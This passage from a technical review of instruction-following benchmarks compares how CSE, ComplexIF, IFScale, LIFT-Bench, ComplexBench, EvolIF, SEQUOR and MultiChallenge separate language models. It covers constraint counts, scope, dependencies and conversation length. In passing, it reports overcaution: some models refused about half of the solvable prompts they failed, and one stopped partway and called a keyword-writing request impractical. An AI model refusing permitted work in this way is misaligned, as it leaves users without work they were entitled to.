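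However, the number of prompts needed rises quickly as models improve. If both invented models cut their failures tenfold, to 0.2% and 0.5%, an unpaired comparison needs about 2,980 one-constraint prompts instead of 286. At 0.02% and 0.05%, it needs about 29,900. Putting ten easy constraints in each prompt and counting them individually would cut the number of prompts to a tenth, if failures stayed independent and the pass rates didn't change.

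Errors in the test also matter more when real failures are rare. Suppose two models satisfy 99.9% and 99.5% of constraints. A perfect checker needs about 1,430 checks to separate them. If the checker wrongly rejects 1% of correct responses at random, most recorded failures are false, and separating the models takes about 6,270 checks. Some items also fail to favor stronger models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) measured discrimination on MMLU by correlating each item's results with the models' scores on all the other items. The correlation was 0.84 for one item but near zero or negative for two others, on which some otherwise strong models did worse than weaker ones. More items like those two would add noise or even favor the weaker model.

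A checker can also be biased against a particular model, and a larger test makes that bias look like a real difference. Vasileva audited an earlier version of her benchmark and found that 10% of the recorded failures were questionable. One constraint banned a letter. GPT-5.4 Pro often avoided the letter in its text and then added a note saying so, which contained the letter. These notes caused 78% of its recorded failures on that constraint. Adding more prompts would have measured this habit more precisely. To solve the problem, Vasileva had models mark their answers and checked only the marked text.

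The most serious limit is that an easy test can't reveal differences that exist only on hard constraints. Such differences can't occur under the Rasch model, because a language model with higher ability has a higher chance of passing every item. Real language models don't always follow that rule. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends the Rasch model to allow for language models that do better or worse on particular items than their overall ability predicts. If two models each satisfy 99% of easy constraints but 60% and 40% of hard ones, an easy test of any size will show a tie. The order can even reverse, as it did for Claude 2.1 and three other models between InfoBench's Easy Set and its Hard Set.

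## Raising the number of constraints

Adding constraints can widen or narrow the gaps between models' scores, depending on how hard each constraint is. Three experiments tested models with different numbers of constraints. Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE) put up to twelve constraints of mixed types in a prompt. ComplexIF, by Xu and colleagues, put up to three difficult constraints in a conversation. IFScale, which Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), asked for up to 500 keywords in one report.

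| Benchmark | Constraints per prompt | Average score on the shortest lists | Widest gap between best and worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSE | 1 to 12, mixed types | 70.7% | 78.1 points, at 5 constraints |
| ComplexIF | 1 to 3, mostly hard | 33.4% | 42.9 points, at 1 constraint |
| IFScale | 10 to 500 keywords | 98.5% | 88.5 points, at 250 keywords |

The ComplexIF row gives task-level rates for its verifiable constraints, and the other two rows give constraint-level rates. In benchmarks where short constraint lists were easier, model scores differed most at longer list lengths.

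### Up to twelve mixed constraints

CSE has 36 types of verifiable constraint, from a ban on one letter to a logic puzzle. One example in the paper requires a short essay on renewable energy in three paragraphs of at least two sentences each. The essay must include the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind", and must not use the letter "e" or any word longer than eight letters.

A program generates each prompt by drawing a set of constraint types, filling in their values, checking them for contradictions, shuffling their order and attaching a topic. The values come from the same ranges regardless of the number of constraints, so adding constraints doesn't make each one stricter.

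Nine pairs of constraint types always conflict, such as a ban on digits and a requirement for numbers with a given sum. Other conflicts depend on the values. No response can have exactly 50 words in six sentences of at least ten words each, or include a required word while avoiding one of its letters. When the program finds a conflict, it discards the set and draws another. It rejected about 32% of sets of four constraints, 82% of sets of eight and 98% of sets of twelve.

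So many rejections could make the long lists unrepresentative, because constraint types that conflict with many others rarely survive. Vasileva found that the surviving constraints, taken individually, were not significantly harder or easier in longer lists. But the program only checks for known conflicts and doesn't produce a response that satisfies the whole list, so some long lists may be harder than intended, or even impossible to satisfy.

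Averaged over the 15 models, the constraint-level pass rate for a list of $k$ constraints follows a simple curve:

$$\text{rate}(k) \approx 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}.$$

The observed average success rate fell from 70.7% with one constraint to 40.7% with eight and 29.2% with twelve. Vasileva fitted a curve to the rates for one to eight constraints. On this curve, each added constraint reduces the success rate to 92.2% of its previous value. The curve predicted the rates for nine to twelve constraints with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

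The task-level rate fell much faster, to 5.7% with eight constraints and 1.4% with twelve. With nine to twelve constraints, the choice of constraints hardly mattered. Models passed 94% of the easiest third of prompts and 44% of the hardest third when there was one constraint, but about 1.5% of each third when there were nine to twelve.

The smooth average hides very different curves for individual models. The table gives constraint-level rates for six of them, followed by the gap between the best and worst models:

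| Model | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 92.9 | 90.4 | 83.8 | 73.4 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9 | 84.8 | 80.2 | 73.0 | 54.0 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 71.7 | 51.0 | 38.7 | 26.6 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77.6 | 66.3 | 49.7 | 26.3 | 17.3 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2 | 52.7 | 46.3 | 44.0 | 40.9 | 36.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4 | 20.3 | 12.3 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
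| *Gap, all 15 models* | 50.0 | 72.6 | 78.1 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 41.4 |
| *Gap, ten models* | 43.5 | 42.6 | 47.7 | 42.9 | 35.0 | 29.5 |

The last row leaves out five models whose low scores were only partly due to failed constraints. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often omitted the markers around their answers, so the program also checked their working notes. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable prompts they failed. Without these five, the gap still peaks at five constraints, but it is only about 4 points wider than at one constraint. Most of the extra spread in the full group comes from these five models, whose scores reflect missing markers or refusals as well as failed constraints.

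The weakest models' scores stop falling at about 12%. Kimi K2.6 reaches that level at five constraints and DeepSeek V4 Pro at eight. Scores stay above zero because even a response that ignores the request will usually satisfy a ban on one particular word. Models satisfied that ban 87% of the time in lists of eight or more constraints.

The task-level gap is also largest at an intermediate number of constraints. With six constraints, GPT-5.5 still completed at least half of the tasks, while the fitted average for all 15 models was about 11%. The other 14 therefore averaged at most 8%, at least 42 points below GPT-5.5, compared with a gap of 30 points with one constraint. With twelve constraints, the average was 1.4%, so GPT-5.5 could have led by at most 21 points, even if the other models completed no tasks.

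### How failures combine, and how that changes the ranking

The task-level rate falls so steeply because failures within a response are close to independent, as the multiplicative model assumes. Vasileva found an average correlation of 0.067 between failures across 601 pairs of constraint types. The few strong correlations, of about 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both an exact sentence count and an acrostic spelled by the sentences' first letters.

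Even weak correlations between constraints can noticeably change the completion rate on a long list. A model that satisfies 80% of constraints completes 17% of eight-constraint tasks if its failures are independent. If every pair of constraints has a correlation of 0.067, it completes about 24%, according to the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for correlated yes-or-no results. Multiplying pass rates therefore gives the right shape for the decline in completion rates as constraints are added, but can be well off for a particular list length.

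Vasileva also reports that models score 26 points above the prediction for independent failures with one constraint, but only 1 point above it with twelve. A single constraint cannot interact with others, so the 26-point gap must come from how the prediction is calculated, probably because it uses pass rates averaged over all list lengths. The shrinking gap is therefore not evidence that failures become more independent as lists grow.

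GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rank first and second on both pass rates, but many other models rank differently on the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 11th on the constraint-level rate and third on the task-level rate. Llama 3.1 405B falls from sixth to 12th.

The overall scores weight the lists differently, which explains part of the change. CSE's constraint-level rate pools all checks, so long lists count for more than they do in the task-level rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second with one constraint and 11th with twelve, so it benefits when short lists count for more. A benchmark's designers can therefore change the ranking by changing how many prompts they include at each length.

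Longer lists of constraints make some easy constraints informative. Models wrote the required number of paragraphs essentially every time when that was the only constraint, but their average over all list lengths was 40%. The pass rate for avoiding a banned word fell much less, from 98% to 90%. With each added constraint, constraints on a response's structure lost twice as large a share of their pass rate as constraints on its wording.

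Some of that loss comes from the limit on response length. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text), though most of the other models kept the lower limit. In a follow-up test that raised only the limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 88% of its pass rate with each added constraint, up from 73%.

Vasileva gave three models five tries at each prompt and counted a prompt as passed if any try succeeded. The largest gains were 22 to 24 points, whereas independent tries would have added more than 50. Models tended to fail the same prompts again, so new prompts would reveal more about the models than extra responses to the old ones.

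### Up to three hard constraints

ComplexIF avoids one weakness of CSE by keeping only tasks that a model has solved. A language model first strips the format requirements from an existing request, leaving a topic. The pipeline then draws one to three constraints from IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues' harder successor to IFEval, while another model plans a conversation of four to ten user turns about the topic.

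Next, the pipeline writes each constraint into one of the user's turns and discards the task if this changes a number or a quoted phrase. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 plays the assistant and gets eight tries at the final response. The pipeline keeps the task only if at least one try satisfies every constraint. After filtering and balancing, the verifiable split has 1,245 tasks with 2,132 constraints. A model under test receives the finished conversation and writes only the last response.

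Xu and colleagues tested 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, completing 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Conversation length had no detectable effect, but every model did worse with each added constraint:

| Model | 1 constraint | 2 constraints | 3 constraints | Share of first score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 | 38% |
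| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.2 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 37% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 26% |
| *Average of 14 models* | 33.4 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 37% |

The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 42.9 points with one constraint to 27.4 with three. The multiplicative model predicts this narrowing for constraints this hard. If two models pass 59.3% and 16.4% of single constraints, the gap between them should be widest with one constraint.

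When constraints were stacked, twelve of the 14 models kept between 26% and 38% of their single-constraint score, whether that score was high or low. The two Gemini models kept about half. Among the other twelve, stacking lowered scores without noticeably increasing the stronger models' relative lead. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 1.35 times as many tasks as Qwen3.5 27B with one constraint and 1.37 times as many with three.

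Adding constraints makes models harder to separate when it lowers their scores by the same proportion. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over Qwen3.5 27B is 3.7 times its standard error on the 573 tasks with one constraint. The lead would be 2.0 times its standard error on 573 tasks with three constraints, but ComplexIF has only 215 of these, and on them it is 1.3 times.

Xu and colleagues describe the decline as roughly multiplicative, but pure multiplication would lower the weaker models' scores much further. Claude Opus 4.6 would keep 17% of its score at three constraints and Qwen3 32B would keep 3%, but they actually kept 38% and 26%. Xu and colleagues found that every model scored above the multiplicative prediction, and they suggest that failures cluster because every constraint in some tasks is hard to meet.

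The judged constraints in ComplexIF's other split are far easier, and models satisfy 90.6% of them on average. Longer lists of constraints do separate the models in this split. The task-level gap between the best and worst models is 15.7 points for tasks with one to three constraints, 26.7 for seven to nine, and 24.7 for 10 to 14.

On the verifiable split, ComplexIF ranks models much as IFBench does. The rank correlation was 0.82 across the seven open-weight models tested on both, although with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.97. Each model's ComplexIF score was only 46% to 67% of its IFBench score, but the lower scores didn't separate the models better. They spanned 14.0 points on ComplexIF and 22.7 on IFBench. If each benchmark had 300 prompts, the gap between the top and bottom models would be 4.2 standard errors on ComplexIF and 5.8 on IFBench.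 ComplexIF makes up for this with four times as many tasks.

Many of its tasks also don't help compare these models. Of the 1,168 tasks analyzed, every model failed the same 421 and solved the same 46.

Reasoning settings also account for some of the spread in scores. Xu and colleagues ran the proprietary models with reasoning on and most open-weight models with it off. In a separate test, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%, above Claude Opus 4.6's 31.5% in the main comparison.

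### Up to 500 copies of one easy constraint

IFScale uses a single type of constraint. The model has to write a business report that includes every word on a list, and a program searches for each one. Jaroslawicz and colleagues took 500 words from the annual filings of American companies and tested lists of ten to 500 words, with five runs at each length. The score is the share of words included:

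| Model | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| Grok 3 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 61.9 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 99.6 | 97.8 | 86.8 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 | 54.4 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| *Gap, all models* | 8.0 | 45.6 | 71.6 | 88.5 | 62.2 |

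Testing with ten required words reveals almost nothing about these models. Llama 4 Scout scored 100% at ten words but came last at 500. Scores across the full group are most spread out at 250 words, but the four strongest models in the table are still within 1.0 point of one another at 100 words and furthest apart at 500. The best number of required words therefore depends on which models are being compared.

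The ranking also changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro goes from last of the four at 250 words to first at 500, though its lead over o3 at 500 is only about 1.3 standard errors because o3's score varied so much between runs.

The 500-word lists stopped separating the leading models within a year. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), a post by Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI applications, describes a rerun of the test in May 2026. Arize first retested three of the original models, and their scores were within 3 points of the published ones on short lists and within about 10 points on the longest. Newer models then scored 100% at 500 words, so Arize extended the vocabulary to 10,000 words.

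GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000 words, apart from a dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half at 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began missing words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. The longer lists therefore separated the models again, although other problems affected the results. Claude's safety filter blocked prompts with certain combinations of words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output allowance on reasoning, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical. The post is also informal and reports few runs, with only 92 calls to GPT-5.5.

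IFScale could saturate even at 500 constraints because they all test whether a model can include a given word. Including one word hardly interferes with including another, so a model that can reliably work down the list and fit in each word will find the whole test easy. When a list mixes different kinds of constraints, changing the text to meet one can break another, such as an exact word count. On CSE's twelve-constraint lists, GPT-5.5 satisfied only 53.0% of the constraints.

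Giving credit only for complete lists wouldn't fix the problem. Even a model that includes each word 99% of the time would complete fewer than 1% of 500-word lists if its failures were independent.

### Does each constraint get harder as others are added?

Results from CSE and ComplexIF seem to conflict on whether adding constraints makes each one harder to satisfy. In CSE, the average constraint-level rate drops from 70.7% with one constraint to 29.2% with twelve. In ComplexIF, the rate is 33.4% with one constraint, 40.1% with two and 37.6% with three, and Xu and colleagues conclude that adding constraints doesn't have this effect.

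The disagreement is smaller than it looks because ComplexIF stops at three constraints, and most of CSE's decline comes on longer lists. Up to three constraints, CSE's average falls by only 9 points. For the ten models without frequent refusals or missing markers, it goes from 69.5% to 70.4% and then 65.5%.

ComplexIF's filter may also hide some of the decline. Suppose the model that plays the assistant has an independent 20% chance of satisfying each hard constraint on each try. Within eight tries, it would solve 83% of tasks with one such constraint but only 6% of tasks with three. The filter would therefore keep hard constraints more often alone than together, leaving the longer lists with an easier mix. That would explain why the pass rate rises between one constraint and two.

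FollowBench's task-level scores could fall as constraints are added whether or not individual constraints become harder to follow. If GPT-4 met each of five independent constraints at its level-1 pass rate of 84.7%, it would meet all five 44% of the time, which is below its actual level-5 score of 61.9%. FollowBench also can't separate the two explanations because it adds new constraints at each level and doesn't test the same constraint both alone and with others.

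Other evidence also supports CSE, including Harada and colleagues' finding that pass rates on single constraints poorly predict pass rates on lists of ten. MMMT-IF tests instruction-following in conversations about images. According to the review in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 100% of its requirements when one applied and 74% when six did. IFScale, in which every constraint is a word to include, shows the same pattern, though for the strongest models it appeared only on lists of more than 100 words.

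### Why a count is a poor measure of load

The three benchmarks separate models most at one, five and 250 constraints, so the best count for one benchmark can't be carried over to another. Kutomanov argues that the number of instructions is a poor measure of load because instructions differ in difficulty. When researchers add instructions to a list, they usually also change the mix of instructions and the difficulty of the underlying task.

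Under the multiplicative model, the number of constraints can be a misleading measure of difficulty. One constraint with a 50% pass rate lowers the predicted task-level rate as much as 69 constraints with 99% pass rates. CSE's requirement that a text state its own word count has a 22% pass rate, equivalent to about 150 constraints at 99%.

Kutomanov's solution is to measure load with instructions that all have the same form. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each for replacing one word with another. Each rule has only one correct result, the rules don't depend on each other, and a program checks every place where a rule applies. A model's *instruction capacity* is the largest number of rules it can be given while still making a chosen share of the replacements correctly.

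In 642,430 checks, GPT-4o mini could follow 37 to 38 rules at a 95% success rate, but only 18 or 19 when the text was as dense as possible with words to replace. Even when the rules are all of the same kind, the difficulty depends on how often they apply as well as how many there are.

The result doesn't carry over directly to other kinds of constraint either. In IFScale, the model has to fit keywords into a plausible report, which is less mechanical than applying a replacement rule. The same model included 94.0% of the keywords when given ten and 65.6% when given 50.

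Kutomanov hopes to use such measurements to express the load of ordinary prompts in a common unit, but has so far tested only GPT-4o mini on artificial text. In the meantime, benchmark designers can publish the pass rate for each constraint on its own alongside the number of constraints, as Vasileva does, so readers can see whether a longer list also contains harder constraints.

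## Changing where constraints apply and how they depend on each other

A request can become harder without adding constraints. A constraint can apply to a whole document instead of one section, apply only if another condition holds, or change partway through a conversation. Models score lower on benchmarks that use these methods, but these benchmarks separate some pairs of models far better than others.

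### Constraints on one section or the whole response

In LIFT-Bench, which Goldstein and colleagues released in October 2026, a model writes a document from an outline and must follow constraints attached to individual sections. In one task, an article about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must be in German, explain how the event began, and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The benchmark checks these constraints against that section only.

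The number of constraints on one section is its *density*. The pipeline writes an outline, proposes a pool of constraints for every section, and then draws a few or many of them. The designers can therefore raise the density while the topics and outlines stay the same. The 784 tasks fall into ten splits:

| Splits | Tasks per split | Where constraints apply | Constraints per section |
|---|---|---|---|
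| Short: few, some, many, numerous | 85 | one of about 4 sections | from up to 2 verifiable and 2 judged (few) to up to 4 of each (numerous) |
| Long: few, some, many, numerous | 66 | one of about 9 sections | same as short |
| Flat: some, many | 90 | the whole response | up to 3 of each (some) or 5 of each (many) |

The flat splits have no outline, and their prompts resemble IFEval's. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are close to a constraint-level pass rate, except that reproducing the outline earns 10% of the score on the other eight splits. Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models and averaged eight responses per task:

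| Model | Short, few | Short, numerous | All section-scoped splits | Flat splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| *Gap, first four models* | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
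| *Gap, all 17 models* | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Higher density separates weak models from strong ones. On the tasks with the fewest constraints of both kinds, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 nano both score near 1. On the densest short split, they score 0.93 and 0.47.

Density separates the leaders much less. The first four models in the table are 2 points apart on the lightest short split and 1 point apart on the densest. Claude Opus 4.8 is an exception. Its gap behind GPT-5.5 grows from 3 points to 11 on the short splits, but only from 2 to 4 on the long documents. The published 95% intervals for the section-scoped averages are about 1 point either way, which is probably too narrow because the 604 tasks share at most 100 topics.

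Constraints in one section can also affect how well a model does on other sections. Goldstein and colleagues compared sections that had the same number of constraints as the rest of the document became denser with them. With each step in density, the section's score fell by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3. These results support Vasileva's finding that constraints get harder to satisfy as others are added, but suggest that the effect is small for some strong models.

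On the flat splits, GPT-5.5 drops by 25 points and ties with GPT-5 nano at 0.71, so these tasks are hard for both models but don't separate them. Flat tasks have far fewer constraints in total, and the drop remains when the comparison includes only tasks with ten constraints or fewer. Credit for reproducing an outline could explain only about 3 points of the drop. One plausible cause is that a model has more text in which to break a constraint when the constraint applies to the whole response.

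The first four models are nearly tied on the section-scoped splits but 18 points apart on the flat ones. The intervals are about 3 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the pipeline doesn't check all of a task's constraints against one another, so some of the gap may reflect how models handle conflicting constraints.

Narrow scope also makes responses easier to judge. In a study by Goldstein and colleagues, people rejected 78 of 305 constraint-response pairs. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, accepted 68 of those 78 failures when given the whole document and 45 when given only the relevant text. That is still more than half, so some of the near-ceiling scores on section-scoped tasks probably include failures that the judge missed.

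### Constraints that depend on other constraints

Most benchmarks treat constraints as a list and count each item separately. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) presented ComplexBench, whose 1,150 instructions also combine constraints in other ways. In a *chain*, the model must complete several tasks in order. In a *selection*, the instructions depend on whether a condition holds. *Nesting* puts one structure inside another, such as a second condition within one branch of the first.

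ComplexBench has 5,306 yes-or-no questions, which a program or an LLM judge answers. The scoring then takes the dependencies into account. If $r_q$ is 1 when the answer to question $q$ is yes, and $D(q)$ is the set of questions that $q$ depends on, the final result is

$$r'_q = r_q \prod_{p \in D(q)} r_p.$$

A failed question voids everything that depends on it. In a chain, each task depends on the one before it. In a selection, every question about a branch depends on whether the model chose the right branch.

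One of the instructions asks for an introduction to a painting, in English if the work contains an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. The painting is the *Mona Lisa*, so the response should be in Chinese. Suppose the Chinese branch also asked for the painting's date and location, and a model gave both correctly but wrote in English:

| Question | Separate verdict | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response introduce the painting? | yes | yes |
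| Does it follow the branch for works without animals? | no | no |
| Does it give the date? | yes | no |
| Does it give the location? | yes | no |

The score falls from 75% to 25% because the date and location no longer count, as the model never followed the branch that required them. The introduction still counts because both branches required it.

This scoring agrees somewhat better with people's judgments. It matched human annotators' preferences on 61.4% of 500 response pairs, compared with 57.4% when every question counted separately. That is a net gain of 20 pairs, which is statistically significant only if the two methods gave different results on about 100 pairs or fewer.

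In the 2024 results, models differ much more on selections than on plain lists of constraints:

| Model | Plain list | Chain | Selection | Selection and chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 88.1 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 67.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.6 | 78.0 | 72.4 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.8 | 73.3 | 70.6 | 57.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.5 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 50.5 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 | 38.4 |
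| *Gap, all 15 models* | 18.5 | 27.4 | 33.4 | 30.8 |

GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 Turbo by 3.6 points on plain lists and 20.4 on selections. Even if all the questions about an instruction passed or failed together, the lead on selections would be about 5.8 standard errors, compared with 1.6 for plain lists. Pairs of stronger models are harder to separate. GPT-4's 4.1-point lead over Claude 3 Opus on selections is 2.6 standard errors if the questions are independent, but 1.2 if they pass or fail together.

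Some of the extra spread comes from the scoring rule, which can widen a gap without making the test more informative. Take a chain of three tasks with two questions each, and two invented models that pass 90% and 80% of questions independently. Counted separately, their scores are 10 points apart. With dependencies, a question in the second task counts only if both questions in the first task also pass, and a question in the third needs four earlier passes. The scores become

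$$\frac{0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5}{3} \approx 74.0\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.8 + 0.8^3 + 0.8^5}{3} \approx 54.7\%,$$

which are 19.3 points apart. But one early failure can now void four later results, so scores vary much more from one instruction to the next. The gap reaches 1.96 standard errors after about 25 instructions, compared with about 16 when the questions count separately. Voiding is still right when the later answers mean nothing without the earlier ones, as with a summary of the wrong text.

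Selections need another safeguard because a model can choose the right branch by luck. In the human-written instructions, the first of two branches was correct about 70% of the time, so a model that always chose it would have done well. Wen and colleagues added versions with different conditions until each position was correct equally often. For example, they replaced the *Mona Lisa* with a painting called *Galloping Horse*, which made the English branch correct. They also measured how often a model got every version in a group entirely right. For selections with nested conditions, GPT-4 did so in only 14.9% of groups.

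When Wen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo long instructions one step at a time instead of all at once, its overall score fell from 68.2% to 65.2%. They suggest that errors in early responses carried over into later ones.

### Conversations that continue until the model fails

In a conversation, a user can add a constraint, change it, drop it, or return to an earlier topic with its own constraints. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduced EvolIF, a benchmark that simulates such a user. A program tracks the topic and the constraints in force, and a language model turns them into natural messages. The benchmark has 150 conversations and 12 groups of constraints, and a program checks nine of those groups.

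The conversations have no fixed length. The simulated user has a *patience* of three, so the conversation ends after three consecutive turns on which the model misses at least one constraint. Any fully successful turn restores the patience to three. Jia and colleagues calculate the share of successful turns in each conversation and average it over all the conversations, a score they call *stability*. These are the results for five of the ten models:

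| Model | Stability | Average turns | Successful turns, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.4% | 19.3 | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.8% | 16.4 | 69.7% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 54.5% | 11.8 | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 10.0 | 57.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 38.6% | 7.9 | 49.7% |

GPT-5's stability of 66.40% is 5.59 points above Gemini 3 Pro's. The scores for smaller samples allow a rough estimate of the error. If each larger sample includes the smaller ones, GPT-5's lead in successive blocks of 30 conversations was 9.2, 1.4, 9.6, 8.1 and −0.3 points. The average lead is 2.7 times its standard error, just short of the 2.8 that a significance test on five values requires. The gap between the two models is therefore close to the smallest that EvolIF can detect, although both are clearly ahead of the weakest models.

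The average length of a conversation has no ceiling, which makes it attractive for comparing strong models. If a model fails each turn independently with probability $q$, the expected number of turns before three failures in a row is

$$\frac{q^{-3} - 1}{1 - q}.$$

A model that fails 10% of turns would last about 1,110 turns, and one that fails 5% would last about 8,420. Observing this difference takes far more turns than counting successes, which would separate the same two models after about 210 independent turns each.

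Failures come in runs. At its pooled success rate of 72.9%, GPT-5 would last about 68 turns if its failures were independent, but it lasted 19. After a failed turn, it succeeded on the next one only 29% of the time. That rate is low partly because of the stopping rule, since every completed conversation ends in three failures. A difficult constraint may also stay in force for several turns, making repeated failures likely.

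More patience widens the absolute gaps between models but not the relative ones. Jia and colleagues also counted the turns each model completed, with partial credit for turns where it met only some constraints. Raising the patience from one to three increased GPT-5's lead over Llama 4 Maverick from 5.0 to 11.9 turns. But the ratio of GPT-5's total to Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 3.5 to 3.3, and its ratio to Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 1.30 to 1.21.

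### Does accuracy fall as a conversation gets longer?

EvolIF can't isolate the effect of conversation length, because its constraints change as the conversation continues and weaker models drop out early. For *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) built 1,400 conversations with a fixed length of 50 turns, in which an invented person asks for help with everyday activities. They judged every response.

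The constraints were taken from real chats and filtered for usefulness. For example, the filtering removed any constraint that models often satisfied without being asked, such as answering in proper English, because it would have raised every model's score without testing whether the model follows instructions. It also removed constraints on which three LLM judges often disagreed.

The constraints arrive in several patterns. The table shows how much accuracy, here the share of responses that satisfy every constraint in force, dropped between the first turn and the last:

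| Constraints | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the first turn | 26% | over 11% |
| Three, from the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, then a second and a third | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The third row overstates the effect of length because the model has one constraint at the start and three at the end. But the order also seems to matter, because accuracy with all three in force was lower than when the user gave them together at the start. When the user replaced a constraint with a new one, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level and then fell again. Constraints therefore become harder to follow the more turns they have been in force, and a new one isn't harder just because the conversation is long.

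The test may also have removed the constraint from some models' input. When a conversation exceeded a model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), the test cut the oldest part, which could include the first turn. This can't explain the result in the last row, where every active constraint appeared within the previous 15 turns.

Xu and colleagues found no such decline in ComplexIF, whose conversations have four to ten user turns. Models satisfied constraints from the opening turn as often as those stated just before the final response. They note that results may differ in much longer conversations and cite SEQUOR as an example.

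Length may not be the whole explanation, since accuracy in SEQUOR fell within five or ten turns of a new constraint. The two tests also differ in who wrote the earlier responses. ComplexIF supplies them, while in SEQUOR the tested model writes its own and may copy an early mistake for many turns. SEQUOR tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, while ComplexIF included stronger models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

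SEQUOR's fifty-turn conversations did separate some of the models it tested. When constraints were added and replaced at random, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-235B stayed above 70% throughout, while most of the others ended below 60%. SEQUOR did not test the strongest models, so it is unknown whether their scores would spread out in the same way.

### Conversations and criteria from people

Simulated users follow rules that may not resemble what people do. The conversations in *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) are partly written by people. Language models drafted the 273 conversations of up to ten turns, and people edited them and wrote a yes-or-no question for grading each final response. In one conversation, the user mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes. The judge only has to decide whether any of the recipes contain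 nuts. With such questions, the judge agreed with human raters 94% of the time, compared with 37% when it read the whole conversation and applied general criteria.

The model has to infer a constraint on the recipes from the allergy. Only 69 of the conversations test whether it keeps following an instruction from the first turn. The others test whether it remembers details like the allergy, handles successive edits, and avoids contradicting itself. As in ComplexIF, scores showed no visible trend with the number of turns.

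The team kept only conversations on which at least three of six leading models failed. In January 2025, those six scored between 12.5% and 41.4%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, although leading models had near-perfect scores on older conversation tests. Progress later seemed to stall, when GPT-5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.1 scored 63.4%, according to Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard. Newer models have since moved well past them:

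| Model | MultiChallenge score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81.95 ± 4.16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78.70 ± 5.30 |
| Muse Spark | 75.52 ± 4.05 |

If the intervals on the latest Scale Labs leaderboard are 95% intervals, the 3.3-point gap between first and second is slightly less than its standard error, so the test does not separate the top two models. The gap between first and third is 2.2 times its standard error, so the test barely separates those two, even though their intervals overlap. The top two both score well below 100%, which leaves room for a better model to pull ahead.

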